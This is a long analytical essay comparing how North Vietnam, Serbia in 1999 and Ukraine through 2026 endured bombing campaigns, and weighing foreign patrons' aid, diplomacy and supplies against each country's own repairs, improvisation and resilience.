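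Imported diesel generators could keep priority users going, but they could not run a steelworks. North Vietnam kept rebuilding its central power stations, which the CIA took as a sign that the generators had not adequately replaced them. Time was a bigger obstacle to rebuilding than money. Restoring all the damaged stations would have cost an estimated $23.4 million, less than a tenth of the economic aid that arrived in 1966. But most of the large plants hit in 1967 needed at least four months of work before they could run even partially, and American aircraft could return sooner. The Uong Bi station seems to have come back into service in May 1967, and bombers hit it again within weeks, a kind of loss that the aid total does not reflect.

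Aid was more successful in offsetting the attacks on fuel. North Vietnam had no oil wells or refineries. Nearly all its fuel came from the Soviet Union through Haiphong, and 13 sites held 97 per cent of its storage capacity. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972) recounts that in November 1965 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, advised that attacking the fuel system would hurt the North's ability to move supplies more than attacking any other single target system, and that the system would recover very poorly. The main attacks began on 29 June 1966 and destroyed most of the storage, but did not cause a serious fuel shortage. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, never again recommended a major escalation of the air war.

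The fuel system survived because the Soviet Union kept supplying fuel and North Vietnam improvised ways to store it. Before the main attacks, North Vietnam had begun to spread its stocks among small tanks and 55-gallon drums. By May 1967 these could hold between 65,000 and 80,000 tons, compared with 128,000 tons at the original sites. The Soviet Union began sending some fuel from its Far Eastern ports, five days' sailing away, instead of from the Black Sea, almost thirty days away. This route used mostly small tankers, which suited the scattered storage. Seaborne fuel imports rose from 170,000 tons in 1965 to 200,000 in 1966. The scattered stocks would soon have run out without these deliveries, and the tankers would have had few other places to unload.

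North Vietnam made no steel. It imported metal, chiefly from the Soviet Union and Japan by sea and probably from China by rail, and seaborne deliveries doubled in 1966. The Thai Nguyen ironworks turned imported steel into barges, pontoons and storage tanks, which the transport system needed. In the spring of 1967, fifteen raids and the loss of electricity stopped the plant's pig iron production and seriously disrupted its metalworking. After that, North Vietnam could import more finished equipment, as Britain had done with steel and aluminium. The attacks also shut the Haiphong cement plant, so North Vietnam had to import cement, which it had previously exported.

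### What American bombers left alone

The most important sanctuary was the territory of the two patrons, including the railways that carried weapons to the Vietnamese border. China also sheltered part of North Vietnam's air force. About 50 North Vietnamese MiG-15s and MiG-17s were in China in November 1966, and about 30 in June 1967, roughly a third of the fighter fleet. North Vietnam drew on these stored fighters to replace losses but did not fly missions with them from Chinese airfields. In June 1967 the CIA thought North Vietnam might ask to operate from China if American attacks made its airfields unusable. It expected the Chinese to be highly reluctant, since this would expose their territory to retaliation, but thought they might allow limited operations under tight control.

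American restraint protected much of North Vietnam's modern economy until 1967. A CIA report from early 1966, quoted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee study, estimated that the campaign's rules shielded almost 80 per cent of modern industry and 75 per cent of the population from air attack. Up to September 1966, the ports of Haiphong and Hon Gai, which together had 66 per cent of the country's cargo-handling capacity, had escaped attack except for Haiphong's fuel terminal. McNamara had warned that hitting targets such as power stations, harbours and factories risked widening the war. For humanitarian or political reasons, the United States had still not mined the harbours or bombed most of the canal locks by June 1967.

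The fear of a wider war had some basis, though the CIA expected a milder response to closing the ports. It judged that the Soviet Union would see the closure as a direct challenge and might consider military action in the area or pressure on Berlin, but thought Moscow would find both options too risky or unpromising. The Soviet Union would more likely keep supplying Hanoi through China and campaign diplomatically against the United States. China was unlikely to enter the war, although it might send combat troops if Hanoi asked. An American president who doubted these forecasts had good reason to hold back, because a wider war could follow if they were wrong.

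From March 1967 the United States attacked many of the industrial sites it had earlier spared, and electricity, iron and cement production collapsed. The campaign did not noticeably reduce North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South, because local industry had contributed little to it. These results suggest that the war effort depended far more on factories abroad than on the spared factories at home. They also suggest that the earlier sanctuary for domestic industry had mattered a great deal to people who worked in it or lived in towns with electricity.

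North Korea had a similar rear area in China during the war of 1950 to 1953. American bombing destroyed most of its cities, but Soviet and Chinese fighters flew from airfields across the Yalu River in Manchuria, which American commanders had orders not to bomb. China also did much more for North Korea than it later did for North Vietnam. United Nations forces had overrun most of North Korea by late October 1950, and a Chinese army drove them back. North Korea is therefore a stronger case of rescue by a patron than North Vietnam, whose own army did its fighting on the ground. North Korea's example may also have given Hanoi less reason to give in to save its factories, by leading it to expect that others would pay to rebuild them. The CIA reasoned in 1967 that the Soviet Union and China would pay for North Vietnam's reconstruction after the war, as they had for North Korea's.

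### What North Vietnam did for itself

The same CIA assessment contains good evidence that aid was only part of the explanation. North Vietnam's undeveloped economy also made it less vulnerable than its dependence on imports suggested. Most North Vietnamese lived by subsistence farming, and the analysts thought that cutting off imports would have little effect on the economy outside industry. If there were no trucks, people could carry goods themselves.

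North Vietnam normally grew about 4.5 million tons of rice a year, but in 1966 bad weather and disrupted farm work left it about 300,000 tons short. This 7 per cent shortfall would probably not have caused famine by itself, but it left little room for another bad harvest. Officials stretched rice rations with maize, manioc and sweet potatoes. In the first five months of 1967 the country imported 178,200 tons of bulk food by sea, more than twice as much as in all of 1966. The CIA believed that these imports had kept the shortage from becoming critical, and warned that it could become so if the shortages continued and imports stopped. Farmers also used imported fertiliser, of which 220,000 tons arrived by sea in 1966, more than the tonnage of fuel.

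Transport is the clearest example of resilience that did not come from patrons. The United States and South Vietnam had bombed 49 of the 61 bridges on their priority list. Photographs of 46 of these showed that North Vietnamese workers had made 99 alternative crossings nearby, including 31 ferries, 18 fords and 15 pontoon bridges. Some were ready before the bombing. Strikes in April 1967 cut the bridge that linked Hanoi with the railways to the north, but the piers for a replacement had been standing for months, and trains were crossing again in about three weeks. Restoring all the damaged bridges to their original state would have cost $20.9 million, but North Vietnam had spent only about $4.5 million on temporary repairs.

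The CIA named mass labour and local materials as the most important resources for keeping transport running. The total weight of goods carried in the country rose from 18.7 million tons in 1964 to 20.2 million in 1966. Railway freight fell by a fifth, but boats and lorries carried more. Imported vehicles, steel and fuel contributed to that result, as did Chinese engineers. However, the engineers worked north of Hanoi, and the transport system also held up farther south.

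The war in the South also needed very little cargo. In the dry season of 1966–67, about 23 trucks a day, carrying some 70 tons, used the main route through the Mu Gia Pass into Laos. The road could carry about 740 tons a day, so even if bombing had halved its capacity, it could still have carried several times the actual traffic. This small need for supplies, which did not depend on how rich or generous the patrons were, helps explain why interdiction failed. The same explanation would not apply to an army that needed thousands of tons of shells and fuel each day.

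Evacuation and shelters kept deaths down. Hanoi and Haiphong had probably moved about half their people out by mid-1967, and the textile town of Nam Dinh had reportedly shrunk from 95,000 residents to between 20,000 and 30,000. The CIA estimated 59,200 casualties up to May 1967, about 40 per cent of them deaths, but warned that its margin of error might be large. Hanoi's mayor admitted that finding food, housing and work for evacuees was harder than moving them. Since most of the country was farmland, evacuees could at least go to places that grew food. Some machinery went with them, including much of the equipment from the Nam Dinh mill.

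Light bombing explains North Vietnam's endurance less well than it explains Britain's. American and South Vietnamese aircraft dropped about 234,000 tons on North Vietnam between March 1965 and May 1967, roughly three times the weight of bombs and missiles that fell on Britain in the Second World War. But less than 3 per cent of the 1966 tonnage fell on the priority list of fixed targets. Most of the rest fell on routes, vehicles and small facilities, many of them in the thinly populated south, where bombs often destroyed little of value. In 1966 the United States spent about $11 for each dollar of damage it caused. For two years, the bombing mostly did not hit the kinds of targets whose loss would most damage a modern economy.

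The evidence on North Vietnam's will to fight is thinner than the evidence on its capacity, because American analysts had to infer will from the North Vietnamese press, captured documents and foreign visitors. In 1966 the CIA thought that the first raids had set off a surge of patriotism and made northerners more willing to support the war in the South. By early 1967 it reported in briefing notes some harm to public morale but no good evidence that the leaders' resolve had weakened. Aid may have strengthened that resolve by making victory look possible, but the leaders had decided to fight in the South before most of the aid arrived.

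### Closing the ports in 1972

In May 1972, during a North Vietnamese offensive in the South, the United States mined Haiphong and the other ports and resumed heavy bombing of the North. This interrupted the main supply route, but the CIA had said in 1967 that doing so would not be decisive. At that time, North Vietnam's railways, roads and ports could handle about 14,000 tons of imports a day and were receiving 5,300. The CIA estimated that the best possible campaign against every route would still leave capacity for 3,900 tons a day, while essential military and economic goods required only 3,000. Under such a campaign, North Vietnam would have to give up modern industry and return to a subsistence economy, but it could keep fighting.

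Events in 1972 broadly fit that forecast. *Communist Military and Economic Aid to North Vietnam, 1970–1974* (1975), by the CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency, puts economic aid at about $700 million in 1971 and between $425 million and $440 million in 1972, and attributes the drop of nearly 40 per cent to the port closure. Economic aid recovered once the ports reopened in 1973. Military aid more than doubled in 1972, from $315 million to $750 million. This difference is consistent with the import routes of 1966, when bulky civil cargo came mostly by sea and much of the military equipment crossed China by rail.

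The figures do not prove that the closure left the army unharmed. The agencies warned that their estimates of military aid had a wide margin of error, and annual totals cannot show how much arrived before the mining. Much of the increase was expensive air-defence equipment, so the dollar value is a poor guide to supplies for troops in the South. In January 1973 North Vietnam signed a ceasefire that left its forces in the South in place. Mining, bombing and heavy battlefield losses had all put pressure on it in the preceding months, and nobody can separate their effects using these data.

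Military aid then fell to $330 million in 1973. Yet by mid-1974 North Vietnam had its most powerful force so far in the South. The two agencies concluded that its strength did not depend only on aid, particularly the aid of any one or two years. This is a good reason not to read too much into a single year's deliveries, but an army can fight for a long time with weapons its patrons sent earlier.

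## Did Serbia have an outside patron in 1999?

NATO bombed Yugoslavia, then a federation of Serbia and the much smaller Montenegro, from 24 March to 10 June 1999. Its president, Slobodan Milošević, had refused a settlement for Kosovo, a Serbian province with an ethnic Albanian majority. Serbia had Russia's diplomatic support for most of those 78 days. It apparently received no foreign weapons, paid for the fuel it could get from abroad, and fought with equipment it already owned. Milošević accepted NATO's terms on 3 June, a day after Russia endorsed them. Serbia had far less help than Britain, North Vietnam and Ukraine, and it gave in, so it is a poor comparison with them.

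### Russian backing

In *The Conflict Over Kosovo*, a RAND study sponsored by the United States Air Force, Stephen Hosmer (2001) argues that Milošević went to war expecting Russia to press NATO into stopping. Milošević had some grounds for this, as Russia had supported the Yugoslav delegation throughout the failed peace talks. On 7 April, Russia's parliament, the Duma, voted 279 to 30 for the government to send military aid and advisers. Milošević also proposed that Yugoslavia join a union with Russia and Belarus.

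Russian President Boris Yeltsin refused to enter the war. United Nations sanctions prohibited arms shipments to Belgrade, and countries that supported NATO controlled the land and air routes to Serbia. The only direct route was by sea through Montenegro, and NATO could have cut it there. Russia also needed money from the International Monetary Fund and wanted Western lenders to reschedule about $31 billion of bad debt. Yeltsin condemned the bombing and suspended formal relations with NATO, but his only military move was to send an intelligence ship to watch NATO's operations from just south of the Adriatic.

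Russia's support may even have harmed Serbia. Oleg Levitin, a former Russian foreign ministry official whom Hosmer cites, thought that Moscow's stubbornness during the talks gave Belgrade a false signal and hardened its position. Britain's leaders had also been too hopeful about American help in 1940, but American supplies eventually arrived in bulk. Milošević was counting on Russia, which had no safe route to Serbia and no strong interest in saving him.

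### Fuel, money and repairs

Serbia relied on its own fuel stocks and on trade. Before the bombing, it drained some storage sites and dispersed the fuel. NATO then largely destroyed both of the country's refineries. NATO initially estimated that it had destroyed or significantly damaged 57 per cent of Yugoslavia's petroleum reserves, though Hosmer thinks the figure may be too high because some of the tanks were empty.

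Much of the imported fuel came through Bar, a port in Montenegro, and some of the suppliers were in countries whose aircraft were bombing Serbia. In April the British newspaper The Independent reported that the Yugoslav state oil company was still taking deliveries of refined fuel from the European Union, including Britain. The Independent also reported that NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said ten ships a day were unloading at Bar, compared with two or three before the war. Oil & Gas Journal's *Serbian oil dilemma* gives NATO's estimate as ten tankers a day, but that figure probably refers to ships of all kinds, since a separate count found only 11 fuel shipments in all of April. One of the 11 was a Russian tanker carrying more than 100,000 barrels.

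The European Union's oil embargo took effect on 1 May, more than five weeks into the war. NATO (1999) welcomed it and noted that several countries outside the alliance were ready to join. Stopping other countries' ships was harder. France and Italy asked whether it would be legal, according to the American Society of International Law's note *NATO Interdiction of Oil Tankers Bound for Yugoslavia*. NATO rejected an American proposal to use force and chose to "visit and search" ships instead, the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported. Hosmer writes that NATO's members never agreed on how to do even that. Russia's energy ministry told reporters that Russia would keep shipping oil because Yugoslavia had already bought it, according to RFE/RL.

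Accounts conflict on whether fuel still reached Montenegro's ports after 1 May. Hosmer reports that none did, because insurance had become expensive and Yugoslavia was a poor credit risk. An article carried by Global Policy Forum reports that some ships were still unloading there and that more fuel was coming up the Danube. American officials did not know how much. They believed that Milošević was paying with money hidden in Cypriot banks, and they had asked Ukraine, without success, to shut down the trade. Smugglers also brought petrol and diesel across the Romanian border, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil and an untidy war*. Some fuel was therefore still arriving in late May, but not enough to maintain Serbian farmers' ration, which fell from eight litres a hectare in April to four in May.

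No government set out to keep Serbia supplied in 1999. Most of its fuel seems to have come from companies and smugglers who wanted the money, and many of the companies stopped supplying it when the risk rose. Paying for supplies doesn't by itself rule out having a patron, since Britain paid cash for American arms until 1941.

Serbia had even less help with money and repairs. The European Union barred its firms from providing services or technology to restore what NATO had destroyed. The Yugoslav government could not pay its pensioners on time. It had promised reservists 700 German marks for each month they served in Kosovo, but many eventually received 700 marks for their whole service. Estimates of the cost of repairing Serbia's infrastructure ranged from $20 billion to $100 billion, and the government had almost no prospect of international loans. Unlike North Vietnam, Serbia had no patron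 likely to pay for rebuilding.

### What NATO could not find or would not hit

NATO aircraft could reach all of Yugoslavia, and by the end of the war they were flying from bases in 15 countries. Yet the Yugoslav army survived largely intact. Its planners had long prepared for a Soviet air attack by building deep bunkers, scattering stores and duplicating communication links. Most of the barracks and headquarters that NATO hit were probably empty. In Kosovo, army units hid among trees and in villages and set out dummy targets. They were also helped by cloud, which covered more than half the sky over 70 per cent of the time.

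Estimates of the army's losses differ widely, but all are small compared with what it owned. At the start of 1999 Yugoslavia declared 1,029 tanks. NATO counted hits on 93 of them, while investigators on the ground found 26 wrecks, some of which may have been self-propelled guns. Yugoslavia's next declaration, which other countries could audit, showed a net loss of nine tanks. Even if every hit NATO counted had destroyed a tank, about 91 per cent would have survived.

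Serbia's air defences gave the army some further protection. They fired about 845 surface-to-air missiles and brought down only two manned aircraft, a success rate about a tenth of that of North Vietnam's missiles. But the threat kept NATO's pilots flying high, often at 15,000 feet. Byman and Waxman (2000), in *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate*, point out that this height made bombing less accurate and raised the risk to civilians.

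This kind of sanctuary suited the army because companies and smaller groups could drive Albanians from their homes without gathering in large formations. Between March and June, the army and police expelled about 863,000 people from Kosovo. The army did not have to face a NATO invasion. Hosmer judges that it could hardly have organised a defence against one if it had stayed scattered.

Serbia could not hide its power stations, bridges and factories, so their survival depended on NATO's restraint. NATO did not bomb targets where it expected many civilian deaths, and it never attacked Belgrade's bridges or telephone exchanges. It also largely spared Montenegro, whose government was pro-Western and had taken in almost 60,000 Albanian refugees, according to The Independent. The Montenegrin port of Bar was therefore a partial sanctuary for Serbia's imports, but NATO reduced its value by bombing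 the railway bridges between Montenegro's ports and Serbia.

NATO showed less restraint in May. It approved a longer list of targets at the start of the month, and on 2 May its aircraft began to short-circuit Serbia's power grid with conductive filaments, whose effects were temporary. On 22 May they switched to laser-guided bombs, which did lasting damage, and by the beginning of June Belgrade had about 6 per cent of its normal electricity. Strike sorties rose from about 150 a day around 1 May to more than 300 a day at the end of the month, though NATO had enough aircraft in the region to fly about a thousand a day.

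### What changed when Russia endorsed NATO's terms

As late as 27 May, Milošević was holding out for a United Nations force without troops from the attacking countries, and he wanted to keep 15,000 soldiers and 10,000 police in Kosovo. Yeltsin then ordered a new strategy, and on 31 May Moscow reportedly signalled that it was willing to deal, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. On the morning of 2 June, Russia accepted NATO's demand that all Serbian forces leave Kosovo. The Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, and the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, took the terms to Belgrade that day, and Milošević accepted them on 3 June.

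This timing suggests that losing Russia mattered a great deal. Byman and Waxman argue that NATO had long been offering similar conditions, and that Russia's clear refusal to support Serbia was new in June. They list Serbia's failure to win Moscow's backing among the most likely main causes of the settlement, along with Milošević's fear of unrest at home and the threat of a ground invasion. They also quote General Michael Jackson, NATO's commander in Kosovo, who thought Russia's decision was the most important single event in ending the war. But they add that Russian pressure would probably have achieved little without the bombing.

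Hosmer gives Russia less weight, counting its change of position among several important causes but judging the cumulative effect of NATO air power decisive. His evidence also weakens the argument from timing, because Russia's move came only eleven days after the lasting attacks on the power grid began. Milošević lost his patron and much of his electricity at nearly the same time, so the dates alone cannot show which mattered more.

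The two causes also worked together. Milošević later said that if Serbia had rejected a plan backed by Russia, its reputed defender, NATO would have used the refusal to justify "even more massive bombing". If he was telling the truth, he had seen Russia's support as a restraint on NATO, and losing it seemed to put the rest of Serbia's infrastructure at risk. Serbian leaders exaggerated this danger, since NATO commanders were complaining about how tightly their governments limited them. Milošević also had a motive to give this explanation, because he had a defeat to justify. Still, it fits what Serbian officials were saying privately within days of the settlement, when one told an American journalist, "We should have realized Russia would betray us."

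Russia's change of position was partly a result of NATO's campaign. Hosmer attributes it largely to Moscow's belief that NATO was about to invade. An invasion would have put Yeltsin under pressure to help Serbia militarily and endangered Western credit and investment for years. In fact NATO was at least two to three months from being able to invade, but the American negotiator, Strobe Talbott, made sure Chernomyrdin knew the option was still open. NATO had found that it could weaken Serbia by putting pressure on its patron, without striking Russia or offering it much.

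Two other readings would make Russia's departure a weaker test. Posen's *The War for Kosovo* (2000) argues that Milošević was trying to divide NATO and settled once it was clear that the alliance would hold, which would make the loss of Russia secondary. Prospect's *Why Milosevic cracked* suggests that Russia had not really abandoned him, and that the two governments were planning to keep north-eastern Kosovo under Russian troops. It notes that Russian television spoke of a virtual partition on 2 June. The plan, if there was one, collapsed when Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania closed their airspace to Russian transports, and Russia gave up its demand for a separate sector on 18 June. However, the Serbian official's complaint of betrayal had already appeared in print on 11 June. He may not have known of any secret plan, but his complaint makes a simple break with Russia the more likely explanation.

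### Eleven weeks

Serbia held out for eleven weeks, whereas the Blitz lasted about eight months and Rolling Thunder more than three and a half years. A society without a material patron can withstand a short war much more easily than a long one. Serbia could use fuel and ammunition it had stored in peacetime, and its people faced power cuts in spring and early summer rather than winter. The army's survival is fair evidence that well-prepared troops can last eleven weeks without resupply, at least when they don't have to fight a large ground war.

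Serbia as a whole conceded after Russia withdrew its diplomatic backing. Its army could still fight, so it did not concede because it was incapacitated. The case provides little evidence about what happens when a patron stops sending goods, because Russia had sent so few. It suggests that diplomatic backing can strengthen a government's will for a time without adding much to its capacity, and that this effect can end within a day.

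No one knows how long Serbia could have gone on without outside equipment and money. A long power cut would have threatened heating in 75 per cent of Serbian homes, as well as water and sewage services. Hosmer thinks the prospect of a winter without these services was one of Milošević's reasons for settling in June. Serbia had no patron able to send generators and transformers, which might have made that prospect less frightening.

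## What keeps Ukraine going under attacks on its power grid?

Russia began bombing Ukraine's electricity system on a large scale on 10 October 2022, eight months into its full-scale invasion. Four years later Ukraine still has a working national grid, though most of its regions entered December 2026 with scheduled power cuts. Nuclear reactors that Russia has not bombed supply much of the remaining power, Ukrainian crews keep repairing the damage, and customers go without power for long hours. Foreign countries provide additional electricity, gas, vehicle fuel, equipment, money and air defence missiles. Ukraine could probably have managed with less of some of these, but with longer power cuts. It has no substitute for the American Patriot missiles that stop ballistic missiles, and by late 2026 it was short of them.

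### The attacks since October 2022

On the first day of its attacks on the power grid, Russia launched 84 cruise missiles and 24 drones and hit 11 important energy sites, according to 虎嗅网's *战火中遭受重创的乌克兰能源设施及其教训* (2026), a review on the Chinese business site Huxiu that draws partly on the International Energy Agency. That winter Russia mostly attacked high-voltage substations. According to Green Deal Ukraina's *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine winter 2025 26*, Russia turned in March 2024 to thermal and hydroelectric power stations, which take longer and cost more to restore. Within about three months it had destroyed or damaged more than 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

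The table gives the capacity of Ukraine's dispatchable power stations, which operators can turn up when needed. It excludes wind and solar. Most of the figures are IEA estimates reported by Huxiu. The 17.6 GW figure comes from *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead* and may be based on a slightly different definition.

| Time | Available capacity (GW) |
|---|---|
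| Before the invasion | 38 |
| After the first year of war | 19 |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 |
| Before the winter of 2025–26 | 17.6 |
| January 2026 | 11.5 |

The winter of 2025–26 was the hardest of the war so far. Peak demand in January was about 18 GW. *Racing against the next winter* (Matuszak, 2026) reports that Russia aimed 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones at the high-voltage network in the eight weeks to 24 February. Strikes also knocked out heating in large cities on a scale not seen before. Several times, about 6,000 of Kyiv's roughly 11,000 centrally heated apartment blocks lost heat for days, and many flats got as cold as 12°C. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that the system still did not collapse.

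Russia kept attacking through the spring and summer of 2026, using new jet-powered drones that fly at up to 600 kilometres an hour, more than twice the speed of the older propeller-driven Shaheds. Launches rose from 350 in June to more than 3,100 in September. By late October several regions had daily power cuts and the strikes were spreading west, according to LB.ua's *Уже без оптимістичного сценарію. Російські масовані атаки погіршили прогнози на зиму* (2026). On 3 November missiles and drones hit more than a dozen power stations and substations in nine regions, according to a Forbes article translated in ИноСМИ's *Больше не осталось безопасных мест. Украину предупредили о страшной зиме* (2026). Two weeks later Russia struck 12 regions in one night. By then Ukraine's energy ministry had counted more than 1,000 strikes on the sector since September, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks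 on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026).

The IEA published *Ukraine’s Energy Security 2026* (2026) on 4 November, in the middle of this campaign. According to the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна's *МЕА рекомендує Україні встановити прайс-кепи на певному рівні* (2026), the IEA thinks a power shortage is likely this winter, with its size depending on Russian attacks and the weather. A month later, LB.ua's *Росія намагається розєднати енергосистему України а імпорт критично дорожчає* (2026) reported experts' forecasts of a shortage of 2.57 to 6 GW. The higher figure is a third of the previous January's peak demand.

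### How a grid fails and how crews restore it

A power system has to match generation to consumption at every moment. When a large power station goes offline, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 cycles a second. If the frequency falls too far, other generators shut down to prevent damage, which deepens the shortage. On 31 January 2026, failures cascaded across seven Ukrainian regions and into Moldova.

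Operators try to prevent such a cascade by cutting off groups of customers in turn. In January 2026 Ukraine could generate 11.5 GW and import at most 2.45 GW, which left it about 4 GW short of peak demand. If operators had shared the shortage equally, each customer would have lost power for a little over a fifth of the peak hours. The actual cuts were much longer, and on 8 February the average household had no power for nearly 12 hours. Hospitals and waterworks have priority, so other customers bear more of the shortage. Damage to the network also often keeps power from reaching the people who need it.

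Transformers are the weak point of the network. Grids send power long distances at high voltage to reduce losses. A line delivering power *P* at voltage *V* carries a current of *P/V* and loses (*P/V*)²*R* as heat, where *R* is the resistance of the wires, so raising the voltage tenfold cuts the loss to a hundredth. Transformers raise the voltage at the power station and lower it again at substations nearer the users. An attacker who destroys them can black out a city while its power stations are still running. An attack on 9 January 2026 left more than 500,000 people in Kyiv without power.

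dengi.ua's *The Power Grid Under Scrutiny* predicts that Russia's main target this winter will be the roughly 140 substations of Ukrenergo, the state network company. They are large, fixed in place and hard to protect completely. Rochan Consulting's *Russian strikes on Ukrainian energy CI* describes how hitting a few key substations can bring down a whole local grid and tie up scarce repair teams. In 2026 Russia has also tried to split the country's grid in two. Western Ukraine has power to spare, but the lines to the east, where shortages are worst, have limited capacity. Electricity from the European Union also enters in the west, so cutting those lines would make imports less useful.

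Repair times range from hours to years. Crews can usually fix drone damage within several hours to half a day, because drones carry small warheads. They can route power around a broken substation or bring in a mobile transformer. A burned-out large transformer needs replacing, and manufacturers build each one to order. A wrecked power station takes even longer. After missiles destroyed the 1.8 GW Trypilska plant near Kyiv in April 2024, its owner said it would have to rebuild the plant from scratch, which would take years.

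Quick repairs help little if the next strike comes before they are finished, as North Vietnam found at its Uong Bi power station in 1967. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter* that by mid-November 2026 repeat strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish repairing it. Oleksandr Danylyuk, a military researcher quoted by ABC News, thinks the attacks are overwhelming Ukraine's ability to repair the damage. Constant switching on and off also wears out equipment that Russia has not hit. When heating fails in freezing weather, workers have to drain the pipes, which often burst when refilled.

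### Electricity from Europe

Ukraine joined its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022. Until the attacks of October 2025, it exported more electricity than it imported. Imports then rose from 415,000 megawatt-hours in November to 1.26 million in February 2026 and covered about 20 per cent of consumption over the winter, according to Matuszak. Hungary supplied nearly half of February's imports, followed by Romania, Slovakia and Poland. Imports that month averaged about 1.9 GW, or three quarters of what the cross-border lines could carry.

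Imports contributed a lot, but they don't explain why the worst of the crisis passed. Average household power cuts shrank from nearly 12 hours a day in early February to under two in early March, while imports fell from about 45,000 megawatt-hours a day to about 25,000. Most of the improvement must have come from repairs, milder weather and longer days.

Imports are also limited to 2.45 GW for Ukraine and Moldova together, and the IEA does not expect them to cover this winter's shortage. They can fall below that limit because Ukraine caps wholesale electricity prices. When power in Hungary or Romania costs more than the cap, traders lose money by bringing it in. The IEA wants Ukraine to set the caps high enough to attract imports in hours of shortage. Ukraine's energy ministry plans new lines that would add 1.5 GW over two years, too late for the winter of 2026–27.

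Nobody knows how Ukraine would have coped if its neighbours had stopped supplying it with electricity. Hungary and Slovakia threatened to do so in early 2026 because they wanted Ukraine to reopen a pipeline that carried Russian oil to them. Neither restricted exports. Slovakia did end an agreement on emergency supplies, but Ukraine had rarely used it.

### Transformers, generators, gas and fuel

Between December 2025 and February 2026, foreign donors allocated almost €1 billion to energy equipment and repairs, more than half of all humanitarian aid to Ukraine in those months. The figure comes from the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2026), a German database of government aid, which does not record how much equipment the money bought. About €580 million went through a fund that pools donors' money to buy specific items. The total is small beside the estimated $91 billion the energy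 sector will need over the next ten years, but a transformer can be worth far more than its price if it reconnects a city to power stations that still work.

Donors could provide equipment and factory time because nobody was bombing their own grids, but many European spares do not fit Ukraine's network. Much of it runs at 330 and 750 kilovolts, whereas most of the European Union uses 400 and 220. Installation can be as slow as delivery, so some of the aid has arrived without yet producing electricity. The IEA thinks that quickly connecting generating equipment already in Ukraine would be one of the most useful steps this winter. In late August 2026, some preparations for winter were only 50 to 70 per cent complete, according to ZN.ua's *До зими встигнуть не все* (2026).

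Gas supply is a clearer success. Strikes in October 2025 temporarily cut Ukraine's gas output by 40 to 60 per cent, but annual production fell by only about 7 per cent, to 17.7 billion cubic metres. Net imports of 6.3 billion cubic metres made up about a quarter of new supply that year. The state company Naftogaz bought most of them, and foreign partners covered 70 per cent of its costs with grants and loans. Storage sites were 16 per cent full in March 2026, compared with 3.5 per cent a year earlier. Lower gas use contributed to this increase, and use fell partly because Russia had destroyed some of the heating plants that burned gas.

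Ukraine depends on other countries for almost all its petrol and diesel. Its last working refinery, at Kremenchuk, was seriously damaged in April 2022 and probably closed for good in June 2025. Imports reached 8.2 million tonnes in 2025, and deliveries rose to nearly a million tonnes a month in December and January, apparently because people were running generators during the power cuts. Households and shops with their own generators still rely on fuel from abroad, much of it from refineries in Poland and Lithuania. Russia has bombed fuel depots throughout the war but has not stopped deliveries, because Ukraine buys from many suppliers.

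### Missiles for air defence

The IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) calls air defence the best protection for energy sites. Ukraine can shoot down cruise missiles and drones in several ways, but its only weapon against ballistic missiles is the PAC-3 interceptor, fired by the Patriot system. Ukraine received about 650 of these interceptors between 2022 and April 2026. Factories can make about 620 a year, and the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, used more than that in its first two weeks.

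Ukraine is trying to collect 300 to 360 Patriot missiles for the winter, according to *Ukraine prepares for the toughest winter campaign by the Russian Federation* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Economist. That is about half a year's production, or half of all the PAC-3s Ukraine had received in four years. President Volodymyr Zelensky believes Russia may have about 600 ballistic missiles in stock, so even 360 Patriots would be fewer than one for each. The United States approved the sale of another batch of missiles to Ukraine on 30 October.

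Ukraine's defense against ballistic missiles is the country's clearest case of capacity falling when deliveries fell short. Zelensky said in August that since the start of the year Ukraine had been receiving about a third as many anti-ballistic missiles as before. The Réseau Bastille article cited earlier reported that the country's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell steeply between March and July. The shortage is probably the main cause, though Russia has also been building more missiles, and larger salvos alone could have lowered the rate.

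The power cuts of autumn 2026 have a second cause, which is that Ukraine now shoots down a smaller share of Russia's drones, and more Patriots would not fix this. The share has fallen from 90 per cent to between 50 and 60 per cent for the jet-powered models, and dengi.ua cites an air defence source who put it at 30 per cent in recent attacks. At the September rate of launches, a fall from 90 to 55 per cent would let about 1,400 drones a month through instead of 310. Russia lowered the share by changing its weapons, while Ukraine's patrons were still sending help.

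### Money and shelter

The Ukrainian state could not pay its bills without foreign money. The European Commission calculated that Ukraine needed €71.7 billion from outside in 2026, according to *The question of long-term EU support to Ukraine* (2026), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM. In December 2025, European Union countries agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion over two years, €60 billion for defence and €30 billion for the budget. The loan would cover about two thirds of the need. Ukraine's public debt had already reached 98 per cent of its annual output.

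Hungary then held up the loan for months, in the same oil dispute that led it to threaten the electricity supply. PISM warned in March that if no money came by April, Ukraine would struggle to keep fighting and maintain all its public services. The loan was being paid out by May and June. Hungary, which had little wish to help, had been able to threaten nearly half of Ukraine's imported electricity and most of its future budget support.

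Neighbouring countries also shelter people. By the end of 2025 more than four million people who had fled Ukraine, about a tenth of the pre-war population, had temporary protection in the European Union. Ukraine does not have to supply their heat, water and electricity, but it also loses their work. They have few alternatives at home. Before this winter the United Nations refugee agency warned that nowhere in Ukraine was safe any longer. In 2024 the IEA cautioned in *The upcoming winter will be a critical test* that a long loss of heat and power could make some places unliveable and send more people abroad.

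### What Ukrainians do for themselves

The work of repair crews is the strongest evidence of Ukraine's own ability to keep its grid running. Available generation rose from about 12 GW after the spring of 2024 to 17.6 GW before the winter of 2025–26, despite continued attacks. Foreign equipment and money helped, but people in Ukraine had to do the work, often at sites that Russia was likely to hit again. After losing about 9 GW that winter, the government planned to repair or rebuild 4 GW before the next winter.

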